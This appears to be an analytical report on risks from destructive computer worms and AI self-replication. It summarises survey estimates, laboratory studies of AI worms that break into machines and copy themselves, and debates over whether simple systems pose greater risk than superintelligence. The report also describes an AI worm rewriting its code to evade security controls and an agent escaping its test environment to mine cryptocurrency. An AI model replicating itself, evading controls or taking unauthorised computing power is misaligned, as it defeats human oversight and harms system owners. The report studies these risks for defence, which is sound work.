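Together these give a chance of about 4% a year, nearly all of it from states. The historical rate since 2009 is higher, about 13% a year, but both attacks counted in that rate used leaked tools, which this calculation leaves out.

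The people most willing to release a worm are the least able to make one, so the risk depends heavily on how much AI helps lone professionals. If AI let a quarter of them develop an elite exploit but changed nothing else, the total risk would rise only from 4% to about 6%, because few could do the rest of the work. If AI also made the rest easy, the total risk would be about 25%. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that was good at developing exploits would probably be good at the other programming too.

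Even that may be too low. The model treats everyone in a class as equally able, but the survey respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals, and a quarter of them would be thousands of capable people. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better. In their own simulations, which use ranges instead of single values, this kind of AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year.

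The estimates cover only worms whose code stays the same after release. They leave out AI worms, such as the one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*.

### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026. The first wave had 21 respondents: 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters", who had scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The second wave had 17 respondents, only 4 of them experts.

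Respondents considered two scenarios for 2026. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the "uplift" scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits with three months of full-time effort. Anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards. These are the median answers from the first wave, with the baseline chances calculated from the reported increases.

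| | Experts: baseline | Experts: uplift | Superforecasters: baseline | Superforecasters: uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a very costly worm roughly triples, and expected damage rises two- to fivefold. Even in the baseline, both groups put the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at about one in a thousand.

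The increases are easier to believe than the totals. WannaCry and NotPetya together imply an average loss on the order of $1 billion a year since 2009, at most a tenth of the baseline answers. Small worms are unlikely to make up the difference, because a few huge outbreaks should account for most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti themselves call the baseline totals implausible. Their sample was tiny, and they recruited whichever experts were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Answers also varied widely. The median expert in the second wave gave a 35% chance that at least one of the most capable states would be willing to release a destructive worm in a given year, while Halstead and Righetti said 3%.

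The median expert expected AI to provide this uplift in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. (A later chapter of the report gives 2032 and 2030.) Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because respondents answered before Anthropic revealed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Earlier models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

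No exploit that Anthropic had reported by mid-2026 met every part of the "elite" definition. The strongest worked against an operating system with too few users to qualify. Expert teams with large computing budgets had also produced these exploits, whereas the scenario concerns moderately skilled people working alone. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations, but Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet the threshold.

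### Would AI help defenders as much?

AI that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also help the company that wrote the software find the flaw and write a fix, known as a patch. But a patch only protects users once they install it, and AI does less to speed that up. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took around 100 days or more to install a patch. Patching has since become faster, at least in emergencies. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched 80% of the servers within ten days. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of common software now install a patch within two weeks to three months.

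They therefore expect better AI to raise the risk from worms in the short term, while users are still catching up. In the longer term, it could raise or lower the risk. Companies can use AI to remove flaws before they sell a product, and defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months as the new software replaces the old. A worm that doubles every hour could finish spreading before most users have heard of it, so how far it spreads depends on how many machines already have the patch when it is released.

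The survey also compared ways of releasing a model with these abilities. The median respondent in each group thought that letting anyone download the model immediately would be less safe than either keeping it on the company's servers, with safeguards against misuse, or giving selected defenders a four-month head start before open release. But respondents disagreed widely about how much either policy would help. Some thought safeguards would stop lone hackers but not states, which could get around them or steal the model. Others doubted that four months was long enough to fix everything the defenders found, and pointed out that attackers would get the model eventually.

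### From lost data to lost lives

A worm could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone. To kill many people, it would have to disrupt things they need to stay alive. In Scientific American, the researchers who built the AI worm list drinking water, food, energy and health care among the systems that now depend on networked computers. These systems may still work to some extent without their computers, however, and the danger from each failure depends on how long it lasts.

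A worm could kill people most directly by disabling hospitals, and worms have already hit some. NotPetya encrypted almost all the Windows computers in one group of Ukrainian hospitals and infected every one in an American hospital network. Halstead and Righetti leave harm to health out of their estimates. Ghafur and colleagues looked for deaths from WannaCry in England, and found fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no difference in mortality. This was a crude test of a short disruption, and it could easily have missed a few deaths or harm from delayed treatment. Longer outages would presumably kill more people, but most people don't need a hospital in any given month, so hospital failures alone could not kill a large share of a population.

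People die within days without water, and water pumps and treatment plants need electricity. Food would take longer to run out, but cities rely on constant deliveries, which depend on fuel, payments and communications.

A worm that wipes office computers doesn't necessarily cut off water or power. Operators can sometimes run equipment by hand, and the pumps and generators are still intact. Damaging the machinery is much harder. The United States and Israel wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site with the Stuxnet worm, but the operation reportedly cost $1 billion to $2 billion and included tests on replica centrifuges. Stuxnet was also tailored to one type of plant, whereas a worm would have to work against many types to cause a global blackout.

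Natural disasters give a rough idea of how many people a long outage can kill. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and some residents waited most of a year for electricity. The official toll is 2,975 deaths, a little under 0.1% of the population, including some caused by the storm itself rather than the outage. The same death rate worldwide would mean about 7 million deaths, less than a hundredth of the 800 million needed to reach the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

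The comparison is limited because Puerto Rico received fuel, food and engineers from outside. If the power failed everywhere at once, nobody could send help. Repairs could also stall, since restarting a grid takes working communications, and communications need power. An outage twice as long might then kill far more than twice as many people. Nobody has observed such a failure, so any estimate of its death toll is conjecture.

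To reach the 10% threshold this way, a worm would probably have to keep power or water off across much of the world for weeks or months, despite engineers' efforts to restore them. No known worm has done that to even one country. Defenders can block a worm with fixed rules and rebuild the machines it has wiped, so it would have to do physical damage that lasted long after it stopped spreading.

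## Can small AI models spread from machine to machine on their own?

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had crossed a "red line" by making working copies of themselves without human help. The claim attracted attention because leading AI companies list self-replication among the gravest risks in their safety plans. Critics replied that the models had run scripts the researchers wrote for them, that they had not needed to break into anything, and that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. The Fudan team later tested 32 models and found that 11 could copy themselves. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which split the job into parts, and none of the seven frontier models it tested could do them all. The models were good at obtaining computing power from cloud providers, but they struggled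 to install copies there and to keep their access. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat, and added that passing every part would not guarantee success at the whole job.

### Models that break in

By 2026, researchers were testing every step of self-replication, including breaking into the target machine. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran an experiment that put working copies of a model on three more machines in under three hours. They also compared different models. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports success rates of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A year earlier, the rates were 6% for Anthropic's models and 0% for OpenAI's, according to Casanova-Mazet, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no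 longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

Those figures measure skill at breaking in and installing software more than self-copying. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their models' parameters, so Claude and GPT could not copy themselves. They instead installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, according to The Slop News' *AI can hack computers and clone itself*. Qwen3.6-27B, a version with 27 billion parameters, copied itself in 33% of tests. If a worm started with Claude and continued with Qwen, Anthropic could not stop it by cutting off access to Claude, but each new copy would be only as capable as Qwen.

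*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes a larger test by a team from the University of Toronto and other institutions. Their worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers released it from one machine into an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and small devices, and let it run for seven days without help. They had planted at least one weakness in every machine but gave the worm no advance information about the network or its flaws. They repeated the experiment 15 times.

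| Step | Machines per run, out of 33 | Attempts that got this far, out of 954 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the weakness | 31.3 | 785 |
| Took control of the machine | 23.1 | 346 |
| Started a new copy there | 20.4 | 306 |

(The paper gives the share of the network that the worm took control of as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%.)

About a third of the attempts ended with a new copy. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, the model found the right weakness and chose a suitable approach but made mistakes in the code. The worm still spread because other copies retried the machines where earlier attempts had failed. The chains of copies were five generations long on average and seven at most.

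The number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line at first, then more slowly as only the difficult targets remained, so the spread did not follow the doubling formula. The count went from one to about 21 in a week, an average of one doubling every 38 hours, compared with seconds for Slammer. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether growth would speed up on the open internet, where copies would not run short of targets so soon.

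The copies in the seven-day runs also did not run their own models, because the researchers had too few graphics processors. A shared pool ran the model for all of them. In a separate test on real hardware, the worm installed a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. Only 5 of the 33 machines in the seven-day runs represented computers with a suitable processor. Copies on the other 28 could break into further machines, but they had to send their queries to a more powerful computer elsewhere. Unless a worm of this kind keeps finding powerful machines as it spreads, more and more copies will have to share each one.

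The model also had a lot of help from ordinary software. On its own, it kept making errors when installing what a new copy needed, so the researchers wrote tools to do the routine work and left the model to sort out whatever went wrong. Critics had raised the same point about the Fudan experiments. This help matters for judging whether a model could escape with no preparation, but much less if a person is building a worm, because that person could write the tools too.

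### Cheap home devices

The Toronto worm needed a type of processor that costs thousands of dollars. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether AI models could replicate using household devices. Anthropic, where both work, published the study on 12 October. It contains several separate experiments, none of which covers the complete process.

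One experiment showed that cheap devices can run a fairly large model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, so the researchers split the model into 15 pieces and connected the boxes. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a page of 400 tokens would take about 17 minutes. The boxes work in sequence, so each spends most of its time waiting for the others (*要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型*, on the Chinese site ifeng, 2026).

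A model split across devices also has to capture many more of them before it can make one full copy of itself. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking into a box and setting it up takes 10,000 tokens. The group of 15 would need seven hours per box, and four and a half days to capture the 15 boxes needed for a second group. If the model worked clumsily and used 100,000 tokens per box, capturing the second group would take more than six weeks.

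A model that fits on one device avoids this problem, but it is less capable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on a small computer that controls part of a house. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than Saxton could read, and passed six of eight simple checks. In one failed check, it produced a command to switch on a garage light, although Saxton had told it to refuse requests for any device outside a list of three, which did not include the light. A 4-billion-parameter version would not fit alongside the computer's normal work.

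Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model, with 9 billion parameters, could get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types. The nine types included Nvidia and AMD chips and Windows and Mac computers, according to ifeng. A fixed program would need instructions for each type in advance.

The test closest to a real outbreak used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers started a worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. Among the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. ifeng counts 39 successful installations and one failure.

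But the model that GLM-5.2 installed was the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. For the worm to keep spreading on gadgets alone, the small model on each one would have to plan and carry out the next infection. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The test therefore did not show a small model spreading itself.

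That gap may be closing. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The copies can pass on what worked without anyone retraining the model. Zhou and Freeman also estimated that small open-weight models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the rate the pair had measured. They think small replicators may be possible soon after.

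The forecast is about matching GLM-5.2 in a greatly simplified test. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps, and that each device had a debugging connection anyone could use without logging in. A small model could therefore reach the forecast level on time and still fail against a device with a password. Zhou and Freeman accept that the simplification makes their results an upper bound, and Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

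### How quickly would defenders have to remove it?

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. Suppose the doubling time is three days and the worm starts on one device. If nobody removes it, it would double 20 times in 60 days and reach about a million devices (2^20 = 1,048,576).

Now suppose that defenders remove the worm from a constant share of infected devices each day. The number infected is

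N(t) = N0 × e^((ln 2 / d − r) × t)

This is the doubling formula with a daily removal rate, r, added, and with d and t measured in days. With a doubling time of three days, ln 2 / d is 0.231. The worm therefore spreads if defenders remove less than about 23% of infected devices a day, and dies out if they remove more. (The formula treats removal as continuous. Defenders who clean up once a day need to remove only about 21%, because the worm grows by 26% between one round and the next.)

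| Daily removal rate | Copies each infected device makes before removal | Infected devices after 60 days | Time to reach a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 1,050,000 | 60 days |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2,600 | 105 days |
| 20% | 1.2 | 6 | 445 days |
| 30% | 0.8 | Less than one | Never |

The second column is the reproduction number. A defence that fails to push it below one still gives defenders more time, and much more when the number is just above one. At 20% a day, they have well over a year to find a better defence.

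A slow worm is also much easier to contain. To stop its growth, defenders have to clean infected machines within an average of about 1.44 times the worm's doubling time. That is a little over four days for this worm, but it would have been 1.7 hours for WannaCry and 12 seconds for Slammer.

Four days is still a tight deadline for a TV box whose owner doesn't know it is infected. A decade ago, half of users typically patched within 100 days, or about 0.7% a day. The emergency repair of Exchange servers in 2021 reached about 16% a day. Even that would fall short of 23%, although the comparison somewhat understates the benefit of patching, which also protects machines the worm hasn't reached yet. Internet providers might do better by blocking the worm's traffic for many homes at once. Zhou and Freeman point out that nobody could shut the worm down from one central place.

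All this depends on the assumed doubling time of three days. The threshold would be 69% a day if the doubling time were one day, and about 5% a day if it were two weeks. Nobody has measured the doubling time of an AI worm outside a laboratory.

### How realistic are the tests?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected reactions from security experts, many of them doubtful. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that ordinary botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, cost their owners little to run. He called an AI swarm's need for a model and computers to run it on "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company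 can notice and cut it off, and if it uses an open-weight model, the attacker has to pay for the computers.

The home-device study, published a month later, weakens the second half of Lee's argument, as the Toronto worm already had. The attacker doesn't have to pay for computing if infected machines do it. TV boxes show that this could work even without graphics processors. But a worm would still be limited on such weak devices, because it could run only a very slow model or a less competent one.

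Models are also large files, and copying them across a network could expose the worm. Slammer fitted into a single network packet. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes even when compressed, and every new copy of the worm needs the model. A company that monitors its network might well notice dozens of machines receiving files of that size. A household probably wouldn't, since 4 gigabytes is about as much data as a film. Zhou and Freeman add that each infected device could instead download the model from a public site. That would hide the traffic better, but the site's operator could spot the pattern and block it.

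Some agents could avoid the problem by copying themselves without the model. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents built with OpenClaw, a framework that helps a language model pursue long tasks. About 50 kilobytes of text files define such an agent. It could copy those files to a new machine in an instant and connect to whatever model is available there. But if that model belongs to a company, Lee's point applies again, because the company can cut the agent off.

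Zhou and Freeman's study therefore partly answers the objections about cost and size, at least for home networks, but not the complaint that the targets were too easy. Nolan quotes a post on X in which Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". Kurtzer noted that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and that the target devices required no login.

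The missing login is the most serious of these points. Because the GLM-5.2 worm never had to break in, the test provides very little evidence of how many real devices it could enter. Existing botnets show that many badly secured devices exist, but not that a small model could find and use them reliably.

The Toronto worm did have to break in, but every machine it targeted had a weakness and none ran security software that could detect or stop it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* acknowledges that real networks mix vulnerable machines with hardened ones. The worm made about three attempts for each new copy when every machine was vulnerable. If only one machine in 20 were vulnerable, and the worm spent as much time on the hardened machines as on the rest, it would need about 60 attempts per copy. A week's spread would then take 20 weeks, giving defenders far longer to respond. However,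 a better worm might recognise hardened machines and skip them. The researchers also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which somebody who wanted to do harm would presumably add.

Kurtzer complains that the researchers told the programs to spread, so the tests provide no evidence that a model would start copying itself unprompted. The complaint doesn't cast doubt on the programs' ability to spread, or make a criminal's worm any less plausible. There is some evidence of other unauthorised behaviour. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked with Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its testing environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining cryptocurrency isn't self-copying, but the agent did take computing power nobody had given it, which is one part of autonomous replication.

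No published test has combined a small model, ordinary home devices, realistic security and a chain of copies that each run the model themselves. Researchers have demonstrated most of these parts in separate experiments but, as AISI warned about RepliBench, a system can manage each part separately and still fail at the whole task.

### What adaptation changes

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible even for AI agents. The internet runs on too many different networks and technologies. That variety has protected it well against worms with fixed rules, such as Slammer and WannaCry.

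It protects less well against a worm that can change its approach. In the Toronto experiments, the same worm got into Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices through weaknesses ranging from outdated software to default passwords. Three machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm read published information about these flaws and took control in 41 of 67 attempts. It sometimes rewrote its own code to get around local security controls, although the researchers had not told it to improve itself.

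Some invented numbers show why this matters for defence. Suppose there are 20 common weaknesses, and each is present on 2% of machines, independently of the others. A worm that can use only one of them can infect 2% of machines, and a patch that everyone installs stops it. A worm that can use all 20 can infect 33% of machines, and patching one weakness everywhere reduces that to 32%.

Adaptation may also remove the need for an elite exploit, which has kept destructive worms rare. An AI worm could instead spread by finding enough ordinary weaknesses, though each would give it access to far fewer machines. Halstead and Righetti's estimate of about a 4% chance of a major worm each year doesn't include this route. The true figure isn't necessarily much higher, because many ordinary weaknesses can be reached only from inside a company's network, and an AI worm is slower and more conspicuous than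 NotPetya was. But an attacker needs different skills for this route, and a model that anyone can download now supplies more of them.

Defenders will have to rely less on patching one flaw after an outbreak starts. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* suggests dividing networks so that one infected machine can reach few others, looking for signs of the worm itself, and using a similar agent to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. Cleaning infected machines may not be enough, because surviving copies can reinfect them, perhaps through a different weakness.

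## Why do some people rank simple or unintended systems first?

An AI worm can spread with far less intelligence than a human expert has. Some people conclude that simple or unintended systems will cause the worst catastrophe, and will do so before anyone builds a superintelligence. Their case has five main premises, though few of its supporters hold all of them:

1. The least capable system able to cause a catastrophe will arrive before any more capable one.
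2. Simple systems are cheaper, so more people can release them.
3. A system can do enormous harm without having goals or making plans.
4. Narrow software already makes other technologies more dangerous.
5. A flawed machine in a dangerous role is likelier to fail than a brilliant one.

### Does the least capable dangerous system arrive first?

One version of this argument, familiar from online discussions of AI risk, draws an analogy with human evolution. Humans may be about the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilisation, because greater intelligence is harder to evolve and the first species to cross the threshold got there before a cleverer one could appear. AI may follow the same pattern if more capable systems are harder to build. The first AI able to wipe out humanity would then be only just capable enough to do it, and would do it before superintelligence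 was built.

Supporters add that as people leave more to automatic systems, a system needs less intelligence to do great damage. In May 2010, trading programs with no general intelligence helped cut the value of American shares by about $1 trillion within minutes, though prices recovered most of the loss the same day.

Critics answer that AI improves in much larger steps than evolution does. Training a model is expensive, so a company wants a clear improvement and may use several times as much computing power as it did for the last one. For example, nobody trained a model 90% of the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, before training GPT-3. One such jump could take AI from well below the threshold to well above it.

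Self-improvement could have the same effect. Making an AI somewhat better takes the skill of a good AI researcher, and wiping out humanity presumably takes more. If so, an AI would learn to improve itself first, and might then pass the extinction threshold without stopping near it. Critics compare this to a pile of uranium, which gives off little radiation until it reaches a critical size and soon afterwards gives off many times a lethal dose. But self-improvement might also stall when an AI is just capable enough to destroy humanity.

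A barely capable AI might also choose to wait. If improving for another week would cut its chance of failure from 1% to 0.0001%, it would have good reason to hold back. A virus or an ordinary worm can't make that choice, so the premise is more secure for simple replicators than for weak general AI.

Even if simple systems arrive first, they may not be the greater risk. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe before superintelligence exists, and that superintelligence then has a 10% chance of causing one. The later risk still adds 9.9 percentage points to the total, because humanity has a 99% chance of surviving to face it. The earlier risk would be larger only if it exceeded about 9.1%.

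### How many people could release one?

Training a leading AI model takes a large company, whereas a single student released the Morris worm. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) tries to estimate how many people could trigger each kind of catastrophe, and counts two for nuclear war. For engineered plagues, if knowledge is the main obstacle, a rough figure is the 180,000 or so people who published at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If money is the main obstacle, a rough figure is the 2,755 people and families who had at least $1 billion in 2021, of whom about two dozen had $50 billion.

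These are counts of people who might be able to cause a catastrophe, but almost none of them would want to. Governments have had nuclear and biological weapons for decades without ending civilisation. Some people who worry more about general AI argue that would-be destroyers are so rare that, by the time one of them gets an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, a leading developer will already have a stronger one that could end civilisation without human help.

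That reply assumes that AI improves quickly. If several decades pass between the first AI that could help someone end civilisation and the first that could do it alone, many more people will get access to the weaker kind. When many people are able to cause a catastrophe, the risk can be substantial even if very few of them are willing to. If each of 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a plague in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year is about 16%.

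But simple replicators are easy to release only where defences are weak, so the number of people able to release them can also fall, as it did for computer worms once better defences had shut out most lone hackers.

### Can something without goals cause a catastrophe?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents the main opposing view. It examines the danger from AI systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning they understand what they could gain by acquiring power over people.

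Mass extinction can happen without an intelligent cause. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe how plants diversified rapidly in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago. Scientists believe the resulting changes to the atmosphere helped cause the extinction of about three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The plants had no aims, but they also had no opponents trying to stop them, and people would respond to a modern threat much faster than ancient animals could adapt.

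Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. An AI that doesn't seek power may do great harm, but it won't resist when people try to stop it, so Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why they would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem in time. In a footnote, Carlsmith accepts that pathogens, computer viruses and grey goo are closer to the dangerous case because they are built to copy themselves, but notes that they still lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

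Carlsmith's argument is convincing for a faulty machine that somebody can switch off, but less convincing for a replicator, which can be hard to stop even if it makes no effort to survive. If mirror bacteria escaped into soil and water, people might notice them and know exactly what to do, but still be unable to do it everywhere. The argument depends on the harm being reversible when people discover it, and the harm from some replicators may not be.

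Another reply is that a person can supply the planning. An intelligence agency could have an AI that is superb at hacking and manipulation but never sets its own goals. Officials would decide which governments to infiltrate, when to act and how to hide, and the AI would carry out their plans. The Stuxnet worm was a limited example, since people planned the whole operation around a program with no understanding of it. With better tools, a small group might take power over everyone else and keep it permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

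One could object that the officials and the AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the example only shifts some of them from the AI to the officials. Defenders of the example answer that this difference matters for prevention, because the things that restrain officials would not help much against an AI with plans of its own. Governments can monitor officials' communications, limit who has access to the AI and punish misuse, and one person can direct only so many systems at once.

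The answer is reasonable, but the example is weak evidence for ranking *simple* systems first. The agency's AI outperforms the best human hackers and propagandists, so it is far from simple, and a person must still intend the outcome. The example better supports the view that deliberate misuse of capable AI could come before AI that acts against its makers.

### Does narrow software make other technologies more dangerous?

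AI models are far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* therefore predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". Its main example is a model that helps a malicious expert develop a biological weapon.

Sotos gives the most detailed version of the argument. He uses "savant" for software that greatly exceeds human performance in one or a few fields, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. Savants matter in biology because designing an organism is largely a search through an enormous number of possible genomes, which software can narrow. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a supercomputer took a day to model how a billion chemical compounds would bind to the virus's proteins. The aim was to find treatments,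 but Sotos argues that similar tools also help people who want to do harm.

Sotos argues that the danger of an intelligence depends mostly on what it controls. Stalin's security services killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938, which Stalin could not have done if he had been living in Switzerland. A superintelligence cut off from the outside world would be harmless, and a newly built one would at first have to use existing weapons and laboratories. Limiting those tools would therefore give some protection against both kinds of threat.

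His mathematical model supposes that N people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has an independent chance P of doing so in any year. The time by which civilisation has a 50% chance of having ended is

T = ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.69 / (N × P)

If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance, T is 231 years. With 30,000 people, it is 23 years. Sotos then adds a superintelligence to the model as one more individual. If it were no more dangerous than each of the others, it would shorten T by 28 days in the group of 3,000 and by less than seven hours in the group of 30,000.

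Anyone who fears superintelligence will reject the assumption that it is only as dangerous as one biologist. So Sotos also considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to 50,000 people. He argues that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more likely than software that wants to kill everyone. The table shows his formula applied to this superintelligence.

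| People able to end civilisation | T without superintelligence | T with it | Share of the annual risk due to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,310 years | 13.4 years | 99% |
| 3,000 | 231 years | 12.8 years | 94% |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years | 63% |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years | 22% |

The murderous superintelligence, once it exists, is the larger risk unless more than about 50,000 people could end civilisation. Sotos's count of published researchers is above that number, and his count of billionaires is far below it. The higher count is hard to believe as an estimate of how many people could end civilisation, because most people who have written five papers on genetic techniques surely couldn't create a plague that would do it. If 180,000 people had been able to since 2015, and each had the assumed one-in-a-million chance of doing it each year, civilisation would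 have had only about a 14% chance of surviving until now. Its survival is modest evidence that fewer people are able to end it or that they are less willing.

Sotos also argues that the risk from people is so high that other risks can add little to it. If people have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point. But the same reasoning would make plagues look minor if a superintelligence were that dangerous. Suppose engineered plagues and a superintelligence each have an independent 99% chance of ending civilisation over the same period. Removing either one raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to 1%, so neither is minor. Sotos can put plagues first only because he expects them earlier.

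He thinks the order is certain, at least for the software. He argues that a superintelligence must by definition excel in biology, so software that excels in biology must exist first. But the definition shows only that such software can't come later than superintelligence. The two could arrive together, because a general model can acquire specialist skills without anyone first building a specialist tool. Claude Mythos, for example, is a general-purpose model that became good at writing exploits.

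A practical objection is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Software trained on text may not be able to teach it. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), nobody knows how far a person could get without this skill, but some barriers to misuse will probably fall substantially. That is enough to support the premise that narrow software raises the danger, but not Sotos's large headcounts, which assume that the remaining barriers hardly matter.

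The same worry applies to computer-controlled machinery. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider viruses with narrow AI that can adapt to many types of hardware and trick people into installing them. They also imagine ransomware that uses its takings to pay people to improve it, so that it becomes more capable without being intelligent enough to improve itself. The danger would grow as homes, factories and vehicles came to depend on networked computers. Yet they think a virus affecting only one kind of system, such as cars or power stations, would not cause extinction. To cause a global catastrophe, somebody would probably have to release many such viruses at once, or one that worked on almost every computer and was built to do as much damage as possible. Antivirus companies could prepare if these viruses appeared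 gradually, but would have little time after a sudden breakthrough or in a coordinated attack.

### Are flawed machines more dangerous than brilliant ones?

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine sets off its bombs automatically under a fixed set of conditions. Richards and colleagues use it to show that a machine can kill millions and still be extremely simple. They argue that if a government put AI in charge of nuclear strikes, a flawed system would be more likely to behave unexpectedly than a superintelligent one.

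*AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (Marcus, 2023) applies similar reasoning to everyday software. Marcus worries about "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but has many users and broad access to other systems. He argues that power matters more than intelligence and often comes from access. For example, one foolish person with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the premise. Leaders may have only minutes to respond to an attack, so planners settle most of the response in advance and rely on machines for much of the warning. Turchin and Denkenberger note that computer errors have been among the main causes of nuclear near misses, and that people prevented the worst by stepping in quickly. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system, which had no general intelligence, mistakenly reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the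 officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

The premise also has a weakness, because people may stop supervising machines as they come to trust them. A more reliable machine is safer in the same role, but people may give it a bigger role. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crude warning system raises one false alarm a year, and that its operators distrust it and catch 99% of its false alarms. It has about a 1% chance a year of causing an accidental attack. A better system raises one false alarm every 20 years, but its operators trust it and catch only half, so its risk is 2.5% a year.

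Automated weapons could also cause harm without controlling nuclear missiles. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss cheap drones that recognise and kill people, and warn that two countries with large swarms could start a war by accident. They think drones are more likely to make the world less stable than to cause a global catastrophe on their own. The book chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor* likewise separates military AI that could be a global catastrophic risk by itself from military AI that adds to existing military risks, and calls for more attention to how it interacts with nuclear weapons. This distinction matters for the ranking because better software could prevent a faulty program from starting a nuclear war, but so could having fewer missiles or giving leaders more time to decide.

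### Would a disaster be enough?

The case for ranking simple systems first is weakest at the step from disaster to extinction. A system that could kill millions may be far from able to kill everyone, and killing everyone may require a very capable system.

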